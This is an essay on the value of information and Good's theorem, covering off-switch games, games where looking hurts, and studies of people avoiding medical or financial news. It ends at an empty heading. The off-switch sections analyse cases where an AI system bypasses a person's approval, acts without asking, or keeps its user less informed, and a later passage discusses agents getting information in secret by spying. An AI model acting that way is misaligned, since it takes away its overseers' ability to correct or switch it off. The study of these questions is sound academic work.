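Neth also argues that allowing agents to refuse free evidence is a much weaker objection to risk-weighted and imprecise theories than critics suppose, because expected utility theory allows it too. The objection still has some force, because a risk-avoiding forager may refuse a test even if she is certain that she will reason perfectly, while an expected-utility maximizer in Neth's examples refuses only because she might make a mistake.

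### Why exact conditionalization is hard

Agents also have reason to expect mistakes because the calculations can be hard. The forager has only two states to consider, but a problem with 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A *Bayesian network* stores the probabilities of these combinations more compactly by recording which facts depend directly on which others, and how strongly. According to Neth, Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that conditionalizing in these networks is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes many difficult ones.

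Suppose a light comes on only if 300 coin tosses meet a long list of conditions, such as "toss 4 is heads or toss 9 is tails or toss 30 is heads". Somebody sees the light come on and wants to know the probability that the first toss was heads. This probability is above zero only if some pattern of tosses that starts with heads meets every condition. No known method can quickly determine whether such a pattern exists for every possible list.

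Neth infers that even AI agents with a lot of computing power will at best approximate conditionalization. He adds that approximating it is also NP-hard, and that for continuous quantities no algorithm can conditionalize in every case. An agent that knows this about itself can't be certain that it will conditionalize, so it can't use Good's theorem to show that it should accept all free evidence.

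But these results describe the worst cases, not how often an agent will meet one. Exact conditionalization is fast when the dependencies in a network have a simple structure, such as a tree. The results also don't show that an agent's errors will be large enough to affect its choices. After the 80 percent test, the forager's correct probability is about 0.90 or 0.37, and she eats if it is above 2/3. An error of less than 0.23 in either direction won't change what she does.

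Even in a closer case, a small error can't do much harm. If her later probability is off by at most 0.01, she will choose wrongly only when the correct figure is within 0.01 of 2/3. The wrong choice then lowers her expected utility by at most 0.01 × 30 = 0.3, where 30 is the difference between her utilities for a meal and for poisoning. So a test worth 3.4 to a perfect reasoner would still be worth at least 3.1 to her. An approximate reasoner loses the guarantee that accepting free evidence is never worse than refusing it, but she can still have good reason to accept most of it.

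### Evidence that overlaps

An agent may also reason perfectly and still be worse off for looking, if the possible results of looking don't form a partition. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow give the example of an unmarked clock with a single hand, which is equally likely to point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. An observer can reliably place the hand only to within one step. If it points at 53, her evidence is that it points at 52, 53 or 54. If it points at 52, her evidence is that it points at 51, 52 or 53.

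She can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is odd, or for one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, she gives each a probability of 1/2 and buys neither. Suppose she looks and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions left open are even, so her probability for an even number rises to 2/3 and she buys the ticket on even, which loses because 53 is odd. She buys the losing ticket wherever the hand points. She can work this out beforehand, so she expects to lose 60 cents by looking.

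She can't correct for this by inferring the hand's position from her evidence, because she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. If she knew it was "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand is at 53, the only position that gives her this evidence. But at 53 she can't rule out that the hand is at 52, where she would have had different evidence.

Good's proof fails here at its first step because position 53 belongs to three possible pieces of evidence, so adding up the pieces of evidence would count it three times. The observer's later probability for an odd number is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, which averages to her initial 1/2. But condition M fails badly, because the number is even whenever her later probability for odd is 2/3.

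Some philosophers would deny that people can be wrong about what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to settle this, but they reply that the advice to look before acting was supposed to be obvious, and it can't be obvious if it depends on a disputed theory of perception.

Another objection is that nobody can act on evidence without knowing what it is. One reply is a traditional example of a dog that is chasing its quarry and comes to three paths, finds no scent on two of them, and runs down the third. The dog acts sensibly on its belief about the quarry, even though it has no beliefs about its own beliefs.

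The most damaging objection to the example seems to be that a glance usually makes the middle position most likely. If the observer gives the true position a probability of 0.8 and each neighbor 0.1, looking will lead her to buy the winning ticket. Ahmed and Salow accept this but show that, with suitable ticket prices, the problem remains whenever each neighbor has a probability above 1/4. They imagine someone whose guesses are right one time in three and never off by more than one step. The example therefore depends on how a particular observer's eyesight works, and on a bet about whether a blurred position is odd or even. Few people make such bets, but nearly everyone sometimes reasons badly, so the example is less worrying for practical decisions than Neth's argument.

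In the original clock case, an observer who noticed which ticket she was inclined to buy could avoid the loss by buying the other. A variant removes this option by keeping the clock visible slightly longer when the number is odd, just long enough for her to identify it exactly, although she can't tell that she had longer. If the number is odd, she becomes certain that it is. If it is even, her probability for odd still rises to 2/3. She therefore buys the odd ticket every time and learns nothing about the number from her inclination. She wins 40 cents half the time and loses 60 cents the other half, so her expected loss from looking is 10 cents.

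In 1989 the economist John Geanakoplos studied agents whose possible observations form a partition but who handle these observations badly, for example through forgetfulness or wishful thinking. Ahmed and Salow explain that Good's theorem can fail for these agents too, but their own observer makes no such mistakes. They also credit Geanakoplos with showing that the theorem can hold under weaker conditions than a partition, though the unmarked clock doesn't meet those conditions either.

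Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's advice with *Conditionality*, the principle that a rational agent will make her act depend on the answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. She can do this without learning the answer. For example, the forager could program a machine to test her mushroom and cook it only if the result is "edible". She would choose the best of her four plans beforehand, with an expected utility of 4.4, and could not spoil it by reasoning backwards afterward. Someone observing the clock could likewise have a computer read the exact position and buy the right ticket.

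The argument for Conditionality is the simple one about counting plans, and it works for any way of ranking them, including risk-weighted expected utility. Learning is therefore valuable to the extent that it lets an agent carry out a conditional plan, and an agent who doubts her own reasoning may do better to have a machine carry it out.

### Options and values an agent hasn't considered

Good also assumed an agent who has a full list of acts and knows how much she wants each outcome. Real people often have to think before they discover an option or learn what they care about. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni, November 2025) extends the theorem to such agents. London and Mohseni model reflection as splitting an act into more specific versions that the agent had not previously distinguished.

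Suppose the forager values eating her mushroom at 1, but has never considered whether to fry it or stew it. She expects that on reflection she will value one at 3 and the other at −1, though she doesn't yet know which. If she ate without thinking first, she would be equally likely to fry it or stew it, for an average value of 1. If she thinks first, she can choose the better way and get 3.

In general, let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities she will assign to the two versions of an act, and q the probability that she would do it the first way. London and Mohseni require that her present utility for the act equal the average she expects after reflection:

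u(act) = expected value of [q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

The larger of u₁ and u₂ is at least as great as the weighted average in brackets, and greater whenever u₁ and u₂ differ. So if she thinks they might differ, reflecting on her best act has strictly positive expected value, whereas Good's theorem guarantees only that the value of evidence isn't negative. The conclusion is stronger here because reflection gives her new acts to choose from as well as new information.

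London and Mohseni also show that reflection can remove a conflict between values. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may think of a kind way to tell the truth, and then she doesn't need to weigh one against the other. They treat acts nobody has thought of yet as parts of a catch-all option, which reflection can split in the same way.

The result still relies on trust in one's later judgments. Suppose a hypnotist will toss a coin and make the forager value frying at 3 and stewing at −1, or the reverse. Her average value for each option is still 1, so the formula is satisfied. She gains 2 by her later utilities but nothing by her present judgment, because the coin has nothing to do with cooking. London and Mohseni intend their model for people who are working out more precisely what they already value. That excludes the hypnotist, but the formula alone doesn't exclude him or a person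 who talks herself into liking whatever she was about to do.

### Letting a person switch the machine off

The most direct use of Good's reasoning in AI safety is to argue that a machine might let people turn it off. A machine that pursues a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked what would change if the machine wanted to satisfy a person's preferences but was unsure what they were.

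In their game, the machine has an action in mind that would give the person some utility U, which could be negative. It can go ahead, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can approve the action or switch the machine off. A person who knows what she wants will approve exactly when U isn't negative, so the machine compares:

waiting = expected value of max(U, 0)

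deciding alone = max(expected value of U, 0)

Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". The person's reply plays the same role as the forager's test.

Neth retells Stuart Russell's example of a machine called Rob that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will approve, with an average utility of 30, and a 40 percent chance that she will refuse, with a utility of 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 higher because it avoids the bookings she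 would have disliked.

*The Off-Switch Game* reaches this conclusion by assuming that the machine is uncertain about what the person wants and that the person is at least somewhat rational. If the person's replies had nothing to do with her preferences, the machine would gain nothing by waiting for one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

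They also studied an adult who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × (average rate at which approval becomes more likely as U rises) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the machine)

The machine therefore has more reason to wait when it is less certain and the person's replies depend more closely on what is good for her. It has less reason to wait when it is already confident and expects her to overrule it by mistake.

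### Two objections

Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, posted in February 2025, objects that a machine might not defer, for either of two reasons. One is that the machine might not value learning, because it weights risks, uses imprecise probabilities or isn't certain that it will conditionalize. As an example of the last case, suppose that Rob would hear Alice's reply correctly but might draw the opposite conclusion about what she wants. If the probability of this mistake is ε, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob should book without asking if ε is more than about 31 percent.

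This objection applies only if the machine has to decide what to do after the reply. If Alice holds a switch that cuts the power, Rob's later reasoning makes no difference, so Rob does not need to trust it. Neth accepts that the two versions of the game differ in this respect.

His other objection is that Alice's reply might not match her preferences. She could misspeak, deceive herself or have a strategic reason to mislead Rob. Suppose Rob is now 90 percent confident that she would like the hotel, with her utility equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her reply is sure to be right. If her reply is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

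0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

So if the chance of a wrong reply is above about 1.2 percent, Rob should book without asking. For any chance above zero, Neth can construct a similar example by making Rob more confident.

Rob satisfies all of Good's assumptions in this example. Good's theorem implies that he should be willing to listen before he chooses, but deferring also means doing what Alice says. If her reply has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, deferring is worth about 39.7, while listening and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. The theorem therefore gives a machine a reason to hear people's objections, but no reason to obey them.

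A machine arguably shouldn't always defer to someone who may be mistaken, and Neth agrees that Rob's choice is reasonable if his initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the game was supposed to make machines safe without requiring anyone to specify human preferences correctly, and giving a machine the right initial beliefs about those preferences may be equally hard. Suppose Alice is really the kind of customer in the first example, with utilities from −40 to 60, and Rob wrongly has the beliefs in the second. With a 2 percent chance of a wrong reply, Rob will book without asking, which gives Alice an average utility of 10, while asking would have given her about 17.5.

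Engineers could try to make a machine assume that people never send misleading signals. Neth doubts this would work, because a machine that understood people so poorly would be bad at many of the tasks they want it to do. He also argues that failures would not be rare, because misleading signals are common, and that even one failure could be irreversible. For example, a machine might stop climate change by a method that permanently turns the sky orange.

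Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, since their formula for an adult who makes mistakes already shows that a confident machine may bypass a fallible person. Neth adds that a safety proof is only as useful as its assumptions are realistic. The strong assumptions used to prove that machines will defer may not describe real machines, and weaker assumptions may not be enough for a proof. He also admits that nothing in current AI designs obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility, so both the proof and his objections may have little relevance to existing systems.

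### When the machine has private information

A machine can also have reason not to defer to a perfectly rational person if it knows something she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

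| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 will refuse, because running the code has an average payoff of −1 for her, and a user with version 2.0 will approve. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest they can get without talking to each other. Asking every time prevents the user from learning which type of code it is.

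If the assistant could tell her the type of code, it could always defer, and she could make the best choice in every case, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal when the machine can report everything it has observed, or when its observations are a garbled version of the person's. If the person's observations are a garbled version of the machine's, the machine never needs to ask. In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows as well as her own preferences, so the machine can always defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also gives private information only to the person.

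A version of Good's inequality still holds for the pair. Giving either of them better information can't reduce the payoff of their best joint plan, but it can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask, which has a payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan has a payoff of 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything people care about, so a plan with a higher payoff may not be worth the loss of control. They also don't know how often cases like these arise in practice.

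The inequality fails if the user doesn't consider why the assistant is asking. In the file example, a fully rational user can infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who uses only her own information and infers nothing from the question. Giving this user more information can lower the payoff for both her and the assistant, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

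## When looking changes the situation or other people's behavior

In Skyrms's film example, Costello learned that his match was dry by striking it, which left it useless for later. Suppose the match had a 90 percent chance of being dry, and lighting it at the crucial time was worth 10 to him. Then saving it had an expected value of 9, and striking it early was worth 0. With a box of twenty matches from the same shelf, he could have struck one and learned a good deal about the other nineteen. Many real tests use up some of what they test, just as the forager's laboratory needs a piece of her mushroom.

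Looking can also change the person who looks. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples to Good's theorem, you can read either a crime novel or a biography, and before choosing you can read a summary of the novel that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 if you don't know who the villain is and 3 if you do, and the biography is worth 6. After reading the summary you would pick the biography, so reading it lowers your utility from 10 to 6.

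Good's formula gives the summary a value of 0 instead of −4. You would enjoy the novel just as much whoever the villain is, so your expected enjoyment conditional on the butler's guilt is still 10. Knowing that the butler did it spoils the book, but the formula omits this effect because it conditions only on his guilt.

Defenders of Good's theorem can reply that this evidence isn't free, as in the earlier case of the detective novel. As a reader commented under Schwarz's post, we can treat reading the novel to find out who did it as a different act from reading it when we already know. Reading the summary rules out the first act, just as striking the match rules out using it later.

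### Predictors

The reply works less well for two of Schwarz's other cases, both of which assume causal decision theory. In the first, you can look out of the window to see whether it is raining before you choose between a black box and a white one. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to. You consider the two predictions equally likely, so by your present probabilities the white box is worth $1 and the black box $0.50. If you don't look, you will take the white box. If you do look, you will become confident that she expected it and take the black box, which is worth less by your present probabilities, so you should not look.

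Looking causes a problem here because you learn that you looked, as well as whether it is raining. It doesn't change the boxes or their contents. The forager whose choice to take a test was evidence about her genes had the same problem.

In the second case, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would choose without guidance. Someone who saw her do it hands you a note naming the box, and you are 90 percent confident the note is right. If you ignore the note, you can expect to get the dollar, because she has anticipated your choice. If you read it, you will follow it and expect $0.90. By your present probabilities each box is worth only $0.50, so Good's formula gives the note a value of $0.40, although reading it would cost you $0.10 on average. The formula values choosing now at $0.50, the expected value of the best available act, but here you can expect $1 from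 choosing now.

According to Schwarz, a repaired proof would need two conditions besides that assumption. The agent's choices must not affect how likely each piece of evidence is, and an act must be as likely to bring a given amount of utility after she learns the answer as it would be if she didn't learn it. His objection about partitions rests on the fact that a person who learns something also knows she has learned it, but this extra knowledge is often harmless. For example, the forager's knowing that her mushroom is poisonous doesn't change what it would do to her stomach.

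When looking has side effects, we can subtract their harm from the value of looking. If looking lowers the utility of every outcome by at most c, it is worth at least Good's figure minus c. The forager's 80 percent test, worth 3.4, would still be worth taking if the sample made her meal slightly smaller, but the 51 percent test, worth nothing, would not. The reply that such evidence isn't free therefore saves the theorem, but an agent must then know what looking will do before she can use the theorem to conclude that she should look.

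### News that arrives too early

Information can also do harm by changing what other people do. Suppose Maya will receive 100 if a coin lands heads, and Tom will receive 100 if it lands tails. Each has a utility equal to the square root of what they receive. If they agree beforehand to share, each gets 50 for certain, which has a utility of about 7.07, and announcing the result afterward does no harm. But if someone announces the result before they can agree, the winner has no reason to share, so before the announcement each has an expected utility of only 0.5 × 10 = 5. Each would give up as much as 25 of their 50 to prevent that announcement, since the square root of 25 is 5.

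In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) showed that if an outsider knew which state would occur, risk-averse people would pay the outsider not to reveal it before they trade, because the news would turn a risk they could have shared into a loss for some of them. A preliminary version of the argument, *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer 1967), dates from the same year as Good's proof.

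Hirshleifer also showed that information can be valuable to one person but worthless to the group as a whole. In his example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 more after a good harvest or 80 more after a bad one. Everyone thinks the good harvest has a probability of 0.6, and they can trade claims to good-harvest and bad-harvest corn. Someone who alone learns that the harvest will be good can sell his claims to bad-harvest corn, which he knows are worthless, and buy 133 more units of good-harvest corn. Being able to learn the harvest in secret raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it at once, prices change, nobody trades, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

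Public news becomes useful when people can produce more. Suppose each person can also invest one unit of corn now and choose to receive 2.5 units either after a good harvest or after a bad one. At the original prices, they all invest for a bad harvest, when corn will be scarcer. A person who secretly knows the harvest will be good does the same, then sells others the claims to corn after a bad harvest, which he knows will be worthless. If everybody knows the harvest will be good, they all invest for a good harvest and end up with more corn.

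People who disagree may also spend more on finding out who is right than the answer is worth to them as a group. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, when knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners are each convinced that their own horse will win and expect to make $90 from betting, they will pay for the race together.

### Being known to know

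A person can also be worse off because someone else knows she has learned something. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, describe a card game they credit to Bruno Bassan and coauthors. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Maya guesses its color aloud, and then Tom guesses. If they name the same color, each gets $2, right or wrong. If they name different colors, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

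If neither has seen the card, Tom names the color that Maya didn't, and each expects $3. If both have seen it, both name the true color and get $2. We can work out the other cases from the same payoffs:

| Who has seen the card | Maya expects | Tom expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Maya, and Tom knows it | $2 | $2 |
| Tom, and Maya knows it | $1 | $4 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| Maya, in secret | $6 | $0 |

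Maya loses $1 by looking openly, because Tom then copies her guess. She can't avoid this loss by promising to ignore what she saw. If Tom believed her and named the opposite color from hers, she would do better to break the promise and name the true color. The forager didn't have this problem, since she could ignore her test without having to convince anyone that she would.

If both players may look openly, both will probably look. Tom never does worse by looking, and if he looks, Maya should look too. Each then gets $2, although each would have expected $3 if neither could look.

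*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) discusses games with a first-mover advantage, in which seeing the first player's move can hurt the second player. For example, two farmers grow the same crop at no cost, and its price is 12 minus the total amount they grow. If neither sees what the other plants, each grows 4 units and earns 16. If one farmer plants first and knows that the other will see her field, she grows 6 units. His best response is to grow 3, so she earns 18 and he earns 9. He would have earned 7 more if she had known that he couldn't see her field.

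In some games, the better-informed player can earn less than the other player. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, explain that the better-informed player may know more about the underlying facts but be less certain about what the other will do.

### When information stays valuable in games

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that people usually describe such cases by comparing equilibria of two different games, one in which a player has the information and one in which she doesn't. (An equilibrium is a situation where nobody can gain by changing only their own plan.) Neyman argues that we should place both situations inside one larger game. A player who gets better information while everyone else's stays the same then can't be worse off in equilibrium.

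To apply this to the card game, suppose Maya gets a private look with some probability. Tom knows the probability but doesn't find out whether she looked. If it is below 1/3, Tom still does best to name the opposite color, so Maya gets $6 if she has looked and expects $3 if she hasn't. If it is above 1/3, he copies her, and she gets $2 either way. Looking itself never lowers Maya's payoff, but Tom's suspicion that she has looked can lower it, even when she hasn't. This partly vindicates Good, but it doesn't help a player who can't look without being seen.

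Information is safer in *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees her a certain average payoff whatever her opponent does. She can still use that strategy after learning something, and the guarantee holds even if her opponent knows she has learned it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend a theorem by Marcin Pęski about these games. When the two players' observations are independent given the state, a change in their information benefits a player in every zero-sum game exactly when her information is at least as high in Blackwell's order as before and her opponent's is at least as low.

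Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) found in *'I Don't Want to Know !'* that this protection requires both players to begin with the same beliefs. Even small departures from that, or from strictly opposed interests, can make a player reject information. In some of their examples, information helps only the player who doesn't receive it.

Information can also be safe when players' interests agree. In *Positive value of information in games*, Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues consider games where, once the players are informed, one combination of payoffs is best for all of them. Some equilibrium then gives them those payoffs, and everyone does at least as well in it as in any equilibrium with less information. A single decision-maker is a special case, so the result includes the easy half of Blackwell's theorem. Two foragers who will share one mushroom and have the same utilities also meet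 the condition. The card game doesn't, because Maya and Tom each do best when the other gets nothing. Even when the condition holds, informed players could still settle on a worse equilibrium, so the result doesn't guarantee that they will get the best payoffs.

### Learning from what others do

Better information can leave people worse off even when nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's choice. Sato and Shimizu (2025), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, study people who decide one after another, each after seeing a private test result and what earlier people did.

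To illustrate with numbers, imagine foragers who come one at a time to an unfamiliar kind of mushroom, which is equally likely to be edible or poisonous. Eating it is worth 3 if it is edible and −7 if it is poisonous, so a forager should eat it only if she is at least 70 percent confident that it is safe. Two tests are available, and both prove that a poisonous mushroom is poisonous three-quarters of the time. For an edible mushroom, the stronger test proves that it is edible half the time and the weaker test only a quarter of the time. Every other result is inconclusive. The weaker test is a garbling of the stronger one, so anyone deciding alone should prefer the stronger test. But if everyone uses the same test, their expected utilities are:

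| Forager | Stronger test | Weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Second | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| Third | 1.31 | 1.45 |

After an inconclusive result, the first forager's probability that the mushroom is edible is 0.67 with the stronger test, so she leaves it, and 0.75 with the weaker test, so she eats it. If she leaves the mushroom after using the weaker test, later foragers can therefore infer that she has proof that it is poisonous. If she leaves it after using the stronger test, they can't tell whether she has proof or is only unsure.

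Sato and Shimizu point out that the problem would disappear if people could see earlier test results instead of earlier choices. They also prove that a better test helps everyone, whatever their shared preferences, if it is likely enough to prove the truth in each state.

True information can also hurt the person who receives it when someone else chooses what to disclose. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a game in which one player goes left or right and the other then picks the final outcome. The first player doesn't know what the second wants, so she compares the worst outcome on each side. The second player can truthfully rule out the worst outcome on the left, which makes the left look safer. In one example, she then goes left instead of right, and his payoff rises from 2 to 3. Such a disclosure can leave her worse off, because on the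 right he might have picked something better for her than the worst outcome there. She might avoid being misled if she considered why he was telling her.

### Staying ignorant or learning in secret

These results complicate the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek knowledge. In his footnote, Bostrom allowed for agents that are transparent to each other, and the card game shows what such agents might do. If Tom can see whether Maya looks, she does best not to look, as long as he doesn't look either. If he can't see her and doesn't suspect her, she does best to look. So the same goal can lead an agent to refuse information publicly or to get it in secret. Omohundro's list of ways to get information included spying and breaking in, which can be worth more than asking openly because other people don't know to adjust their behavior.

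*Strategic commitment to forgo information* reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people saw two games and each person chose whether to learn, for free, which one they would play. Before the game began, the experimenters told each player what the other had chosen. Participants understood that not knowing could make the other person more cooperative, and they tended to forgo the information when theory predicted they would.

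If people can publicly refuse information, anyone deciding what to tell them has to make sure they are willing to look. Taneva and Wiseman (2022) study this problem in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*.

An agent benefits from staying ignorant only if others believe it is ignorant. If Tom thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Maya has peeked, he copies her guess and she gets $2 even if she hasn't peeked. She then loses nothing by peeking, and she gains if he sometimes names the opposite color. An agent that is very good at learning in secret may therefore have little reason to refuse information, because nobody would believe that it had refused.

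Information also gets harder to keep secret as an agent uses it. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) ran laboratory experiments on repeated zero-sum games in which one player has private information and the other sees every move. Each time the informed player acts on her information, she may reveal some of it.

Looking can become worthwhile again if Tom can read Maya's plan as well as see that she has looked, and if she can't change the plan afterward. She could plan to name a color at random, and he would name the opposite one, so each would expect $3 as before. She could do even better by planning to name the true color slightly less than two-thirds of the time. Tom would still gain slightly by naming the opposite color, and she would expect nearly $4. When her plan is visible and binding, the argument from counting plans works again, because she can commit to ignoring the information and Tom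 will believe her. So ignorance helps an agent most when others can tell whether it has looked but not what it will do with what it sees.

### Wanting not to know

Some people want to stay ignorant for its own sake, whether or not anyone is watching. In Kornhauser's standard example of deliberate ignorance, Liza decides not to find out whether she has the gene for Huntington's chorea after a relative is diagnosed with it. Suppose she has a 50 percent chance of having the gene. Knowing would let her plan better, which would raise her utility by 3 on average, but bad news would cause dread that lowers it by 10. Finding out would therefore change her expected utility by 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, so she chooses not to.

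Alaoui points out in *The value of useless information* that the standard expected utility model does not distinguish a gamble whose outcome a person sees from one whose outcome she never sees. To represent Liza's preference, we have to list "has the gene and knows it" and "has the gene and doesn't know it" as separate outcomes. Learning the result then changes the outcome, so again the evidence isn't free. But this doesn't help the claim that almost any goal favors knowledge, because not knowing is one of Liza's final goals. If we assign utilities to outcomes at random, as Tarsney and Gallow do, we have no reason to expect agents to like knowing a fact for its own sake more often than they dislike it.

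Liza may still want someone to use the information for her. She could ask a lawyer to read the result and arrange her insurance accordingly, as long as he never told her what he had arranged. She would get some of the benefit of better planning without the dread. She also needs to know some things to avoid learning the result, such as which letters from the clinic to leave unopened.

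## What people and AI systems do when information is free

Many people face the choice that Liza faces in Kornhauser's example. Huntington's disease is incurable. It usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50, damages movement and thinking, and leads to death about twenty years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene, and since 1993 they have been able to find out for certain with a blood test. The result matters for deciding when to retire and whether to have children, so someone who cared only about making such decisions well would usually want to know it.

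### A genetic test that few people take

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013, corrected 2016) analyzed a study of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk for Huntington disease and had not taken the genetic test when they joined. Over ten years, only about 7 percent took it, and about 5 percent took it before they had any symptoms. The study may have attracted people who were reluctant to be tested, but testing rates among everyone at risk are similar.

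Money doesn't explain much of this. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, and the consultations that most centers require perhaps doubled the total. Insurance would have covered the test, but many people paid for it themselves, probably to keep the result private.

At regular visits, participants estimated their chance of carrying the gene, and a clinician who didn't know whether they carried it examined them for signs of the disease. As the signs got worse, the real probability rose toward 100 percent, but participants' average estimate rose only from about 40 percent to just over 50. Even among untested people whose signs left the clinician more than 99 percent sure they had the disease, 11 percent said they had no chance of carrying the gene. The clinicians didn't share their ratings, so these people weren't ignoring a diagnosis. But they could have noticed many of the symptoms themselves,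 and Oster and colleagues allowed for the chance that they hadn't.

Untested people also behaved as if they were healthy. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't. Untested people retired at about the same rate as those who knew they didn't have it, with some sign of a difference only at the highest levels of risk.

Good's theorem assumes that an agent conditionalizes, and these people apparently did not. Oster and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people also get utility from looking forward to a healthy future. A healthy person who plans for health gets a utility of 1, a sick person who plans for sickness gets 0, and a sick person who plans for health gets −Ω. Before they learn the truth, people also enjoy or dread the future they expect, and the model gives this feeling weight δ. Someone who hasn't taken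 the test can choose any belief about her health, but she has to act on it.

Suppose her probability of having the gene is p, and she tells herself that she is healthy. The test would on average improve her plans by pΩ, but it would also cost her pδ in lost hope, so

value of testing = p × (Ω − δ) − cost of the test

The formula holds until her risk is high enough that she would stop planning for health even without a test. If p is 0.5 and Ω is 0.6, the test is worth 0.05 before costs when δ is 0.5, and −0.05 when δ is 0.7. When Ω is larger than δ, the value rises with p, which fits the finding that people were more likely to take the test as their symptoms got worse.

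Hope and dread about the future don't by themselves explain why she refuses the test. If she honestly put her chance of being healthy at 50 percent, the test would either double her hope or remove it. Her average hope would stay the same and her plans would improve, so she should take the test. Her refusal makes sense only if she can believe what she likes until she learns the truth, or if being certain of bad news hurts more than twice as much as an even chance of it. Oster and colleagues conclude that in their model a person who avoids the test isn't making a mistake, since she can misjudge her health and still correctly predict how the test would affect her.

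### Investors in falling markets

Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, asked whether people look at their investments less often when they expect bad news. They compared the number of times people logged in to their accounts each day with the level of the stock market relative to its average over the previous four days:

| | Swedish state pension accounts | Accounts at Vanguard, a US fund company |
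|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2002 to October 2004 | January 2006 to June 2008 |
| Average logins per day | 10,903 | 416,916 |
| Extra visits when the market was 1% higher | 120 to 140 | 18,000 to 23,000 |

The increase is just over 1 percent of daily visits in Sweden and about 4 to 6 percent at Vanguard. An investor who looked only to decide whether to trade should look most after large movements in either direction. Karlsson and colleagues therefore tried to separate looking from trading. In the Swedish data, look-ups had a correlation of 0.35 with the market after controlling for trades, while trades had a correlation of only 0.04 with the market after controlling for look-ups.

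These figures are daily totals, so they can't show which investors looked away. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) used panel data on logins and found that they fell by 9.5 percent after the market declined. But Gherzi (2014) studied individual active online investors and found that they looked more often after both gains and losses. People who trade a lot have more use for bad news, which might explain the difference.

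Karlsson and colleagues suggest that a loss hurts more when a person sees the exact figure than when she only suspects it. But if she doesn't look, she gets used to the loss more slowly, so part of it will hurt again later. Suppose a suspected loss causes 1 unit of pain, looking adds 0.5, and not looking adds 0.2 later. She would feel 1.5 units of pain if she looked and 1.2 if she didn't, so she doesn't look. After a gain, the same numbers measure pleasure, so she looks.

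This behavior is a weak counterexample to Good's theorem. In the model, investors only delay the news, and a person saving for a distant retirement may have no decision that depends on her current balance. In Sweden, investors logged in nearly ten times as often as they changed their investments. If a saver's balance would not affect what she does, the theorem gives her no reason to look, in good times or bad. To explain why she looks more after good news, we need to add something to the theory, such as the pleasure of seeing a gain.

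### Not wanting to know who gets hurt

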